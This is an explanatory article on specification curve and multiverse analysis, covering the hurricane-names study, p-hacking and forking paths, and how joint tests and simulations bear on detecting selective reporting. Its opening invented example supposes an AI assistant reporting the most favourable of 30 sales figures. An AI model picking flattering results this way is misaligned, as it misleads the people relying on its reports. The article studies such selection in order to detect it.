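# Specification curve and multiverse analysis as detectors of cherry-picked analytic choices

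## Cherry-picked analytic choices and the idea of running all the alternatives

Specification curve analysis and multiverse analysis are closely related statistical methods for testing how much a result depends on analytic choices. These are decisions with two or more defensible options, such as which year to start from or which observations to leave out. An analyst who tries several options, or who looks at the data before settling on one, can end up with a result that few of the other options would have produced. Both methods rerun the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Their current names date from 2015 and 2016, although economists were attempting something similar by the early 1980s. Researchers have since begun to apply them to analyses that AI systems write.

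### An invented example

A company sells in two regions and has one rival. Its yearly sales from 2019 to 2024 are 100, 80, 90, 96, 100 and 104 in the North, and 100, 96, 98, 99, 100 and 100 in the South. The rival's sales are 100, 90, 95, 98, 100 and 102. Someone asks an AI assistant how the company is doing, and the assistant reports that sales "rose 30%".

This is true of the North since 2020, where sales rose from 80 to 104, or 30%. But the figure depends on three analytic choices. The analyst can measure growth to 2024 from any of five start years, and for the North, the South or both regions summed. The analyst can also measure growth against the company's starting level alone, or subtract the rival's growth over the same years. Five start years, three groups and two baselines make 30 combinations, called specifications, each of which yields one result. For example, with both regions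 summed since 2020, the company grew 15.9%, from 176 to 204, and the rival grew 13.3%, from 90 to 102. Subtracting the rival's growth gives the company a lead of 2.6 percentage points.

| Start year | North | South | Both | North minus rival | South minus rival | Both minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2020 | 30.0 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 2.6 |
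| 2021 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | −5.3 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | −3.1 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

*Growth to 2024, in per cent; in the last three columns, the difference from the rival's growth in percentage points.*

The median of the 30 results is 2%. Five are negative and four are exactly zero. The reported figure is the largest, and the next largest is 16.7. The lowest result, −9.2, also starts from 2020, because the rival did worse than the South that year and so had more to recover.

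A multiverse analysis means filling in and publishing the whole table. A specification curve plots the same 30 results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. If the assistant picked the 30% because it was the biggest number available, that was selective reporting, which means choosing what to report by looking at the results.

Whether all 30 figures belong in the table is debatable and depends on the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. A manager who wants to know how well the North has recovered from its slump needs only one cell, and 30% is the right answer. A shareholder who reads "sales rose 30%" will probably think it describes the whole company, but the table has only five figures for the whole company's own growth, between 2% and 15.9%. The figures therefore vary partly because the questions differ and partly because the same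 question can be answered in different ways.

### Chance, and what a p-value assumes

The sales figures are complete counts, so chance plays no part in the 30%, but research data usually come from samples. Suppose the figures came from a sample of shops, and the North's lead of 16.7 points over the rival since 2020 had a standard error of 8 points, which is roughly how far such an estimate tends to fall from the true value. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the true lead were zero. Here it is about .04. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below .05, as it is here. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about 1 to 32 points. Over many repeated samples, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value.

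Both calculations assume that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. With 30 independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one p-value falls below .05 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The 30 sales specifications share most of their data, so their chance would be lower, but still well above the nominal 5%. Selective reporting aimed at statistical significance is called p-hacking.

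### Why checking the number does not help

An auditor with the spreadsheet can divide 104 by 80 to confirm the 30%, and could confirm any other cell in the table too. The figure is misleading because of where it falls relative to the 29 results the assistant left out, which a reader can't learn from the sentence "sales rose 30%".

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated this with a real experiment in *False-Positive Psychology*. Twenty undergraduates listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, those who had heard the Beatles song were younger on average (20.1 years against 21.5, p = .040). The song could not have made them younger, yet every number in the report was correct and the statistical test was standard.

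The three researchers then printed the full version. They had recruited 34 students, some of whom had listened to a third song, by the children's group the Wiggles. The researchers had also asked the students about several other things, including political orientation, the square root of 100 and which Canadian quarterback had won an award. They had looked at the results after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was .33. A reader of the short report could not have recovered any of this. Simmons and colleagues point out that posting the data would not necessarily help, because a journal that lets authors drop a condition from the article would presumably let them drop it from the data file too.

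"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the now-common term "researcher degrees of freedom" for flexibility in collecting and analyzing data. It reports simulations of 15,000 samples in which every observation came from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. Choosing between two correlated outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. The rate was 11.7% when controlling for gender was optional, and 12.6% when the analyst ran three conditions and could drop any one of them. An analyst with all four options found a significant result in 61% of the samples.

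None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to the ambiguity of the decisions combined with the researcher's desire for a publishable result. They checked how about 30 articles in one psychology journal excluded slow responses in reaction-time experiments, and found several kinds of rules, including fixed cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these is defensible, so a researcher who needs a particular result can usually find a defensible rule that produces it.

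### Forking paths

The researcher in those simulations tries several analyses and keeps what works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that trying several is not necessary. They write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for the analytic choices, and distinguish four procedures:

- *T(y)*: there is one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- *T(y; φ)*: there are many possible tests, and the researcher fixes the choices before seeing the data, for instance by preregistration, which means filing a dated plan.
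- *T(y; φ(y))*: the researcher runs one test, but the data shaped the choices, so that other data would have led to another test.
- *T(y; φ_best(y))*: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

In their view, most researchers do *T(y; φ(y))*. When critics say so, the researchers think they are being accused of running many tests and reporting the best. They truthfully deny this, but the denial sounds like a claim that they fixed every choice beforehand. An analyst could reach the 30% this way in good faith. She opens the sales file, sees the slump in the North, thinks recovery from it is obviously what to measure, and computes a single number. If the slump had come in the South in 2021, she would have measured from there, and that choice would have seemed just as obvious.

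Gelman and Loken's clearest example compares two papers published in *Psychological Science* in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius reported that ovulation made single women favour Barack Obama and married women favour Mitt Romney. The first team counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. The second used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each team found a significant result with its own rule. Beall and Tracy answered their critics that days 6 to 14 were standard practice in the field and that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken take them at their word, but argue that if many women had worn red in the first days of the cycle, the team could have switched to days 17 to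 25 as the comparison and still have been following the literature.

This criticism faults researchers for what they would have done with data they never had, and Gelman and Loken admit that it might seem unfair. They reply that a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what they would have done with other data. They add that neither team had preregistered its rules. Another possible objection is that the paper would of course have been different with different data, because a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this, but say that accepting it means giving up the p-value, which no longer means what it is supposed to mean. They think that having many possible analyses would do little harm with large effects, large samples and good measurement, and they do not say that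 the published claims must be false, only that the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Earlier attempts to show all the alternatives

Economists recognized the problem a generation earlier. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described colleagues fitting many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and reporting the one or several they found pleasing. He included himself, saying he sometimes kept the observations from the 1950s and sometimes dropped them, and he wondered whether the choice depended on what he had eaten for breakfast. He wanted researchers to report how their conclusions change across whole ranges of assumptions, instead of the usual table with a few alternative columns.

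Leamer's example was capital punishment. He regressed 1950 murder rates in 44 American states on his full list of variables, and the result implied that each execution deterred 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables a model must contain and which were optional, and worked out the most extreme estimates each could produce. A "right winger", who insisted only on the variables about punishment, could get anything from 0.9 to 22.6 murders deterred per execution. A "bleeding heart", who insisted on the economic variables, could get anything from 25.6 murders deterred to 12.4 murders caused. Three of the five could find either that executions deter murders or that they cause them. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

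Extreme bounds analysis drew two complaints that also matter for the methods that descend from it. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, objected that its arbitrariness exactly parallels that of the selective reporting it was meant to replace. Someone still has to decide which variables count as doubtful, much as someone has to decide which 30 specifications go into the sales table. The second complaint was that the test is too strict. Levine and Renelt applied it in 1992 to the many variables that economists had linked to economic growth, and almost none passed. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, replied that hardly any could, because a variable fails if its estimate changes sign or loses significance in just one regression out of thousands.

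Sala-i-Martin's remedy was to look at the whole distribution of estimates and ask how much of it lies on each side of zero, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. For each variable he ran 30,856 regressions, one for every way of adding three of the 58 other candidates to a fixed core, and found far more variables related to growth than extreme bounds had. He retitled the paper *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* before it appeared in the *American Economic Review* in May 1997. In the sales table, the extremes of −9.2 and 30 support no conclusion about growth, but the distribution leans towards modest growth because 21 of the 30 results are above zero.

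Epidemiologists developed the same idea under the name "vibration of effects". Ioannidis (2008), in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, argued that flexible analysis combined with selective reporting exaggerates even real effects, and proposed a "vibration ratio" of the largest to the smallest effect from different analyses. For the North's own growth in the sales table, that ratio is 30 to 4, or 7.5. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, turned this into a standard procedure and applied it to 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables that might be associated with mortality in a large American health survey. They chose 13 adjustment variables, each of which can be included or left out, giving 2¹³, or 8,192, possible models. Later software, presented in *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis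 for robust discovery*, fits millions of models.

Most of this work varied the list of control variables. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and colleagues (2016) focused instead on how researchers exclude, transform and code raw data before fitting a model. They named multiverse analysis and applied it to research on fertility, religiosity and politics. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) covered every kind of analytic choice in a draft titled *Specification Curve*. They proposed reporting all reasonable specifications, defined as those that fit the theory, that the researcher expects to be statistically valid, and that are not redundant. They also proposed a joint test of whether the curve as a whole differs from what one would expect if there were no effect. The final version was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

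The terminology is still unsettled. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, lists nine overlapping terms and proposes "multiverse analysis" as the umbrella term for all transparent and systematic versions of the approach.

### Robustness and selection

A table like the one for the sales data is direct evidence of whether a result is robust, meaning that most reasonable specifications give something similar. Whether anybody selected the result is a separate question. If the company had announced in 2019 that it would judge its northern manager on growth from 2020 to 2024, nobody would have selected the 30%, but it would still be the largest of the 30 results. Short and colleagues make the general point that preregistration can curb p-hacking without showing whether an effect survives other defensible choices. Now suppose an assistant computed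 the North's growth from all five start years and reported the biggest figure. That figure was selected, but the simple claim that the North grew is still robust, because all ten results for the North, with or without the rival, are positive. A result that is extreme among the alternatives is a reason to ask how the analyst arrived at it, but it doesn't prove that the analyst went looking for it.

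How well anyone can tell whether a result was selected depends on the kind of evidence. In a simulation, the programmer writes the selection in, so they know exactly where it is. In an experiment with AI analysts, which are language-model agents that write and run their own analysis code, the experimenter sets the instructions and can log every run. When many human teams analyse the same data, the organisers see what each team reports but may not see what it tried and dropped. A person or AI agent reanalysing a published paper usually has the data and the final result but no record of the steps between them. Simmons and colleagues could print what was missing from the Beatles report because they had left it out themselves, whereas Gelman and Loken were reading other people's papers and had to argue from what the researchers might have done.

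## How a specification curve is built and tested

In 2014 Jung, Shavitt, Viswanathan and Hilbe published *Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They argued that people find a storm with a feminine name less threatening and take fewer precautions, so more people die. The journal then printed four letters from critics who analysed the data in other ways and found that the effect went away. Simonsohn and colleagues made this paper the main example for specification curve analysis because experts were already arguing over how to analyse its data. The method has three steps: list the reasonable specifications, estimate them all and plot the results, and then test the whole curve at once.

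### The original analysis

Jung and colleagues started from 94 Atlantic hurricanes. Nine people rated how feminine each name was on a scale from 1 to 11. The researchers left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), and modeled deaths in the other 92 with a negative binomial regression, which is common for counts that vary more than the simplest count model allows. They tested whether the effect of the name grew with the storm's damage in dollars (an interaction), not whether feminine names went with more deaths overall. The model also let the effect of the name vary with the storm's minimum air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

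Simonsohn and colleagues thought these choices reasonable, but they noticed that Jung and colleagues had dropped Katrina and Audrey only after running the regressions with both storms included. Jung and colleagues said they did this because the model fitted badly. A textbook by Hilbe, one of Jung's coauthors, suggests 35 ways to deal with that kind of bad fit, only one of which is adjusting for outliers. Jung and colleagues had also tried controlling for the year, and left it out of the main analysis because it was not significant. The paper discloses both decisions, but both depended on the data, so Gelman and Loken's criticism that other data could have led to another test applies to them.

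### Which specifications are reasonable

Reasonable specifications are those that fit the theory, look statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. Jung and colleagues hypothesized that feminine names lead to more deaths, so a test for an overall difference fits the theory at least as well as their interaction does. On validity, Simonsohn and colleagues considered but left out a version of the negative binomial model for data with unusually many zeros, partly because only about 10% of the hurricanes killed nobody. Their example of duplication is taking the logarithm of a variable plus 1 and of the same variable plus 1.1. The two give almost the same numbers, so including both would give one result extra weight in the curve.

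The researcher then lists the analytic choices and the reasonable options for each, combines the options in every possible way, and drops any combination that makes no sense. The hurricane analysis involved five choices: which storms to include, how to measure femininity, which regression model to use, what form the effect should take, and what to control for. The published version of *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes the options in a supplement. Two of the five choices have two parts, so the table has seven rows.

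| Choice | Original analysis | Alternatives | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadliest storms left out | Katrina and Audrey | None; Katrina only | 3 |
| Costliest remaining storms left out | None | One, two or three | 4 |
| Femininity of the name | Rating from 1 to 11 | Male or female | 2 |
| Measure of damage | Dollars | Logarithm of dollars | 2 |
| Regression model | Negative binomial | Ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of deaths plus 1 | 2 |
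| Form of the effect | Grows with damage and with low pressure | Grows with damage alone, or with damage and wind speed, storm category or an average of all three strength measures; or one overall effect | 6 |
| Control for time | None | Year, or an indicator for storms after 1979, each interacted with damage | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 1,728, the number that Simonsohn and colleagues report. That total requires all twelve combinations of the first two rows, but their supplement lists only six ways to leave out storms: none, Katrina, Katrina and Audrey, or those two plus one, two or three of the costliest. Six ways would give 864 specifications. *Boba* (2020), a paper about software for this kind of analysis, repeats the exercise and also counts seven decisions and 1,728 combinations.

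Each alternative needs a reason that doesn't depend on its result. Damage in dollars is extremely skewed because a few storms did far more than the rest, and taking the logarithm removes most of the skew. Linear regression on the logarithm of deaths plus 1 had already been used in a well-cited study of deaths from natural disasters. One reason to use a plain male or female indicator is that raters agree less about how feminine a name is than about whether it is male or female. When Simonsohn and colleagues asked 32 people online to rate all 94 names again, the new ratings correlated at .98 with the originals overall, but at only .67 among the male names and .83 among the female ones.

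The set still leaves out defensible analyses. Tropical storms too weak to count as hurricanes also have names and kill people, and including them would more than double the sample. The official list omits some hurricanes, such as Diane in 1955. Simonsohn and colleagues agree that varying the list of storms would be sensible, but they kept it fixed because adding data is harder for most papers.

They consider this step subjective, because only an expert can judge which analyses are justified, and experts will disagree. In the teaching slides *Specification Curve Analysis*, Cosme (2022) relays advice from the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad to include options that are equally good and exclude those that are clearly worse, such as a less reliable measure. If nobody knows whether two options are equivalent, the analyst can plot them as separate curves and treat the result as exploratory.

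A researcher who wants a particular result could therefore choose a convenient set of specifications instead of a single one. Simonsohn and colleagues think this is harder to hide, because any reader who knows the field can see that an option is missing. They also suggest preregistering the curve, which commits the researcher to all the valid analyses and shows which choices the conclusion depends on. An ordinary preregistration commits the researcher to only one of those analyses and whatever conclusion it happens to give.

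### Reading the plot

The plot has two panels that share a horizontal axis. In the upper panel, each dot is the estimate from one specification, and the dots are ordered from lowest on the left to highest on the right. The lower panel has a row for each option, and marks directly below each dot show which options produced that estimate.

A curve for the sales data in the invented example would run from −9.2 to 30. The last dot would have marks below it in the rows for 2020, for the North and for no comparison with the rival. The first dot and the second and third highest dots would also have marks in the 2020 row. Marks that bunch at the ends of a row indicate that the choice matters a lot, as the start year does here. An option that makes little difference has marks spread evenly across its row.

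In the hurricane plot, the height of each dot is the estimated number of extra deaths when a storm has a feminine name instead of a masculine one. To put the two measures of femininity on the same scale, Simonsohn and colleagues compared the average rating of the female names with that of the male names. They also calculated every effect for a storm with average characteristics. A plot of all 1,728 dots would be unreadable, so they drew the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the others.

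The estimates run from about 1 fewer death to 12 more, with a median of 1.63 more. Of the 1,728 specifications, 1,704 have the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 (2.1%) are statistically significant, all in the predicted direction.

An analyst gets a negative estimate only with a rather odd combination of choices, including leaving out the year, using the logarithm of damage and running a linear regression. Another version of the plot, in the published supplement, shows the share of specifications in each part of the curve that used a given option. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates had no control for time, compared with about a fifth of those near the median. The highest estimates also tend to come from specifications without this control, so leaving out the year produces extreme results in both directions.

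An analyst can also use the lower panel to question extreme estimates. In the rerun in *Boba*, most estimates were positive and below 20 extra deaths, but some were larger. *Boba* traced the large ones to particular combinations of choices and found reasons to distrust them. The remaining specifications still gave a small positive effect. This is useful but risky, because the analyst is removing specifications after seeing their estimates. Each removal needs a reason other than the size of the estimate, such as a model that fits the data badly.

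### What the critics disputed

The four letters in PNAS made different complaints. Christensen and Christensen, and separately Maley, objected to including storms with more than 100 deaths, which they considered outliers. Malter wanted the model to include an interaction between a storm's intensity and the damage it did. Bakkensen and Larson thought damage should not be in the model at all.

More computing can't settle these disagreements about which analyses are valid, but the curve made it unnecessary to settle them. Simonsohn and colleagues kept the same storms and treated damage in the same way as Jung and colleagues, and found that changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. A reader can side with Jung and colleagues against every critic and still see that the finding depends on details that nobody has a strong view about. Simonsohn and colleagues counted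 nearly 1,700 specifications in which the effect goes away and 37 that support it.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson distinguish two reasons why researchers reach different conclusions from the same data. The researchers may disagree about which analyses are valid, in which case they need better theory. Or they may largely agree about which analyses are valid but have reported different ones. They can tell which has happened only if each publishes a full curve rather than a single estimate.

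As with the 30% in the sales example, the curve doesn't prove that anyone selected the result, because somebody who fixed every choice in advance could also have ended up among the 37.

### Testing the whole curve

Counting significant results isn't enough to tell whether feminine storm names lead to more deaths, because some specifications would be significant by chance even if names made no difference. All 1,728 specifications use nearly the same storms, so no simple formula gives the number to expect by chance. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate that number by shuffling, a technique that goes back to the statisticians Fisher and Pitman in the 1930s.

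In an invented example with a single specification, six storms killed 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 22 people, and the storms with 9, 14 and 22 deaths had women's names. Those three killed 15 people on average and the other three killed 7.7, a gap of 7.3. If names have no effect, each storm would have killed the same number under any name. There are 20 ways to give women's names to three of the six storms, and four of them produce a gap of at least 7.3 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or .20.

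The joint test does the same thing with the entire curve:

1. Estimate all 1,728 specifications on the real data and summarise the curve in one number, such as the median estimate.
2. Shuffle the column of names, so that each storm gets a random storm's name, and leave everything else about the storms as it was.
3. Estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary number.
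4. Repeat the shuffling and the estimation 500 times, which takes 864,000 regressions.
5. Find the share of shuffled data sets whose summary number is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value. A shuffled data set that ties exactly with the real one counts as half.

There are many ways to summarise a curve in one number. The 2015 draft uses three and gives these results:

| Summary of the curve | Real data | p-value |
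|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 extra deaths | .459 |
| Specifications with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 | .156 |
| Specifications with the predicted sign and p < .05 | 37 of 1,728 | .850 |

On all three measures, the real data look like data in which names have nothing to do with deaths. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives the .850. Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that the hurricane finding is not robust at all. Names could still have an effect, because with 94 storms and death tolls from zero to 1,833, a real effect of one or two deaths per storm could easily go unnoticed.

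The published version keeps the median and the share of significant results. Its supplement also uses Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a distance from zero in standard errors and adds the distances. The total reflects how strong each result is, whereas the share of significant results counts p = .049 and p = .0001 equally. Stouffer's method normally requires independent tests, so Simonsohn and colleagues compare the total with its values in resampled data.

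The joint test gives a false positive only 5% of the time, even when some of the specifications are flawed. If a regression model finds significant effects too often because its assumptions don't hold, it will also do so in the shuffled data, so the excess doesn't bias the comparison.

### Why agreement in sign is weak evidence

The p-value for 1,704 of the 1,728 specifications agreeing in sign is .156, even though this looks like the most impressive of the three results. Getting 1,704 heads in 1,728 independent tosses of a fair coin would be about 40 standard deviations from the expected number, but specifications that share data are far from independent.

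The six invented storms show why. Suppose one specification compares the average deaths in the two groups and another compares the medians. In the original data, storms with women's names were deadlier by both measures. In 16 of the 20 possible assignments of names, the same group is deadlier by both measures. If the specifications were independent, we would expect 10. They agree more often because the same storms can raise both measures, as happens when chance gives women's names to the storms with 22 and 14 deaths.

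More generally, if two estimates are each normally distributed around zero and have a correlation of ρ, the probability that they have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50% when the correlation is zero, 86% when it is .9 and about 95% when it is .99. Many of the hurricane specifications differ only in whether they leave out one more storm or use a slightly different measure of strength, so we should expect high correlations. If all 1,728 regressions were identical, their estimates would agree in every shuffled data set, and that agreement would carry no information.

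For this reason Simonsohn and colleagues compare the observed share with its distribution across shuffled data sets, rather than with one half. In each shuffled data set, they calculate the share of estimates that have the dominant sign, which is the sign most of the estimates in that set have. Even unanimity may not be enough. In the draft's other example, a résumé experiment, all 90 specifications had the predicted sign, but the p-value was .125. A statement such as "98% of specifications agree" therefore means little without knowing how much agreement there would be if there were no effect.

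### What shuffling assumes, and what to do without random assignment

Shuffling the names assumes exchangeability, meaning that any storm could have received any of the names. Simonsohn and colleagues treat the hurricanes as a natural experiment because forecasters choose the names before they know how bad a storm will be. However, the assumption does not quite hold over the whole period. Atlantic hurricanes had only women's names from 1953 until men's names were added in 1979, so a hurricane in 1960 could not have been called Andrew. (The supplement mistakenly says that the earlier storms had male names.) If the earlier storms killed more people for some other reason, such as poorer forecasts, feminine names could appear to increase deaths even if they had no effect. A stricter test would shuffle only the names given since 1979, but it would include fewer storms. The real curve looked ordinary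 even without this restriction, so the problem did not produce a false positive here.

Most data in social science and medicine don't come from random assignment at all. People who spend more time online also differ in age, income and health. Shuffling their hours online would break those links as well, so the shuffled data would differ from the real data in more than the absence of an effect. For such data Simonsohn and colleagues use a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the existing one. Cosme lays out the procedure:

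1. Estimate every specification on the real data.
2. For each specification, remove the estimated effect from the outcome. If a specification says that each hour online lowers life satisfaction by 0.5 points, someone who spends 4 hours online and reports a score of 5 gets a new score of 7. In the adjusted data, the estimated effect is exactly zero.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the adjusted data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
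4. Estimate all the specifications on the new sample and summarise the curve.
5. Repeat the last two steps 500 or 1,000 times and compare the real curve with the results.

Each new sample of people should be drawn once and used for every specification. Otherwise the results would lose the correlation that makes them agree by chance, and the test would overstate the evidence.

Cosme's example uses simulated data on mental health and life satisfaction and runs 40 specifications. These combine four measures of poor mental health, such as depression and anxiety scores, with different ways of handling extreme values and different control variables. Thirty of the 40 show a significant negative association, and none shows a significant positive one. The median estimate is −0.31 standard deviations, and the bootstrap gives a p-value below .001.

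The bootstrap assumes that the observations are independent draws from the population and numerous enough to represent it. If they come in clusters, such as pupils in the same school, the analyst has to resample whole clusters. Bootstrap p-values are approximate, whereas those from shuffling are exact under exchangeability. The bootstrap also doesn't distinguish correlation from causation. If every specification leaves out the same common cause, the joint test will correctly reject the hypothesis of no association even when the causal effect is zero.

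Simonsohn and colleagues checked the bootstrap version with a simulation. They generated counts that did not follow a Poisson distribution and analysed them with Poisson regression, which assumes that they do. Each of five specifications used a different proxy that correlated at .85 with the true cause. When the cause had no effect, the ordinary regressions gave a significant result more than 40% of the time, and the joint tests did so about 5% of the time. When the cause did have an effect, the joint tests detected it more often than any single specification, and Stouffer's method detected it most often. All five proxies were equally good, so the simulation does not show how the tests perform on sets that mix good specifications with poor ones.

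### How multiverse analysis differs, and the software

The two methods share the first step and much of the second. According to FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, they differ in how they display results and in their use of inferential statistics. For their multiverse analysis of a fertility study, Steegen and colleagues drew a histogram of the p-values from all the specifications. They added a tile plot, a grid with one cell per specification, to show which results are significant. The grid makes it easy to see when a result is significant only if two particular options occur together. A specification curve scatters those specifications along its horizontal axis, but it shows effect sizes, which a histogram of p-values does not.

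A multiverse analysis in this original form has no joint test. For the hurricane data, the histogram would show 37 p-values below .05 in the predicted direction, and readers would have to decide whether 37 is a lot. They might guess from the 5% threshold that chance alone would produce about 86. That is the correct average if every specification has an accurate false-positive rate, but when specifications are correlated, the number can vary widely from one data set to the next. The methods now differ less in practice, since anyone can run a joint test on a multiverse analysis or draw a tile plot for a specification curve.

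The main software tools are specr and multiverse, both R packages, and Boba, which turns one annotated script into a separate script for every specification. For years, specr's developers chose not to offer a joint test. Their guide on R-universe, *Inference with specification curve analysis*, explains that such a test makes sense only if the choices are truly arbitrary, which is often hard to establish. They added the bootstrap version because users kept asking for it, but they still worry about misuse. They recommend at least 1,000 resamples, and preferably 10,000, instead of 500.

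## What theory and simulation say about detecting selection

The published hurricane result is one of only 37 significant results among 1,728 specifications. How strongly this suggests selection depends on how common selection is and how often analysts who don't select still report a result at the edge of a specification curve, and nobody knows either rate.

### From an extreme result to a selected one

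Suppose 1,000 analysts each publish one result, and 200 of them, the selectors, chose theirs by looking at the results. A result counts as extreme if it falls in the 5% of its specification curve that most favours the analyst's conclusion. If 60% of the selectors and 5% of the other analysts publish extreme results, 120 extreme results come from selectors and 40 from the others, so an extreme result has a 75% chance of coming from a selector. Of the 840 analysts with less extreme results, 80 (9.5%) are selectors.

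An auditor who flagged every extreme result in this field would catch 60% of the selectors, and a quarter of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumptions | Selectors among extreme results | Selectors among other results |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 75% | 9.5% |
| 5% of analysts select, not 20% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 50% of analysts select | 92% | 30% |
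| 12.5% of selectors land in the extreme 5%, not 60% | 38% | 19% |
| 20% of the other analysts land there, not 5% | 43% | 11% |

The 5% figure for other analysts would be right if they effectively chose specifications at random, since 5% of specifications are in the extreme 5%. But analysts follow the habits of their field and their own judgment about what is valid. If the usual method in a field gives high estimates, most honest analysts' results will be near the top of the curve. Short and colleagues point out that independent teams with the same data get different results through defensible decisions, not error, so some honest results will always look unusual.

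The 60% depends on how selectors search. If someone tries *k* specifications at random and reports the most favourable, the reported result falls in the top 5% of the curve with probability 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*. This is 23% for five tries, 40% for ten and 60% for eighteen. The formula holds even though the specifications share data, because it depends only on their rank in the curve.

Someone who stops at the first significant result is harder to catch. If 40% of a curve's specifications are significant in the desired direction, the first one this person finds has only a 12.5% chance of being in the top 5% when the curve is ranked by p-value, as the table shows. In the hurricane curve, only about 2% of specifications are significant, so any significant result a p-hacker could report would be extreme. A curve is therefore most useful for detecting p-hacking when few of its specifications are significant.

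### What the simulations have measured

No published simulation appears to have measured how often specification curves or multiverse analysis detect cherry-picking, or how often they raise false alarms, so both rates are unknown. A simulation could measure them by having some simulated analysts fix their choices in advance and others search for a good result, then counting how many in each group the method flags. Simmons and colleagues included selection in their simulations, but they counted how often it produced false positives and did not test a method for detecting it. Later simulations of specification curves and multiverse analysis include either a real effect or no effect, and check whether the method correctly identifies which.

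Steegen and colleagues, who invented multiverse analysis, wrote in 2016 that it is not a formal test of selective reporting, unlike p-curve analysis, which looks at the distribution of significant p-values across studies. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (also a coauthor of the 2016 paper) later wrote in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that "the multiverse is not forensic". A multiverse analysis requires no record of which analyses a researcher ran and no guess about which they would have run on other data. It shows only that the analysis could have been different.

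Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of these methods. A critic can show what else a published study might have found. An author can try to persuade readers that a conclusion holds whichever analytic choices they prefer, as Rohrer did in arguing that birth order has little effect on traits such as risk taking. A researcher can also try to answer a question when it is unclear how to analyse the data. Rohrer and colleagues are most sceptical about this last use, mainly because it requires every specification to address the same question.

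### Specifications that answer different questions

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people for a study of inflammation and depression. They set the true direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20 standard deviations. The data included four biomarkers of inflammation, one a much worse measure than the others, along with age, pain, fatigue and a genotype. To imitate a mechanical multiverse analysis, they combined 19 ways of using the biomarkers with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers.

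The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01. Only 27% were significant, and some of those were negative. A reader would reasonably conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression.

Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else has to account for their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that cancels the real effect. Fatigue is a collider, a variable that both the cause and the outcome influence, and an analyst should leave it out. Age is a confounder because it influences both inflammation and depression, and leaving it out of this analysis causes bias.

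Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice to combine equally good options, exclude worse ones and analyse uncertain ones separately rests on three types of analytic choice, all of which occur in their example:

- *Equivalent.* Three common cut-offs for outliers left between 283 and 289 people in the sample, and there was no reason to prefer one.
- *Non-equivalent.* A sum of several biomarkers measures inflammation better than any one of them. Four measures that each correlate at .60 with the thing they measure can correlate at .83 with it when added together.
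- *Uncertain.* A researcher might not know whether fatigue is a collider or a mediator, meaning a step on the path from inflammation to depression. Both causal models fit these data equally well.

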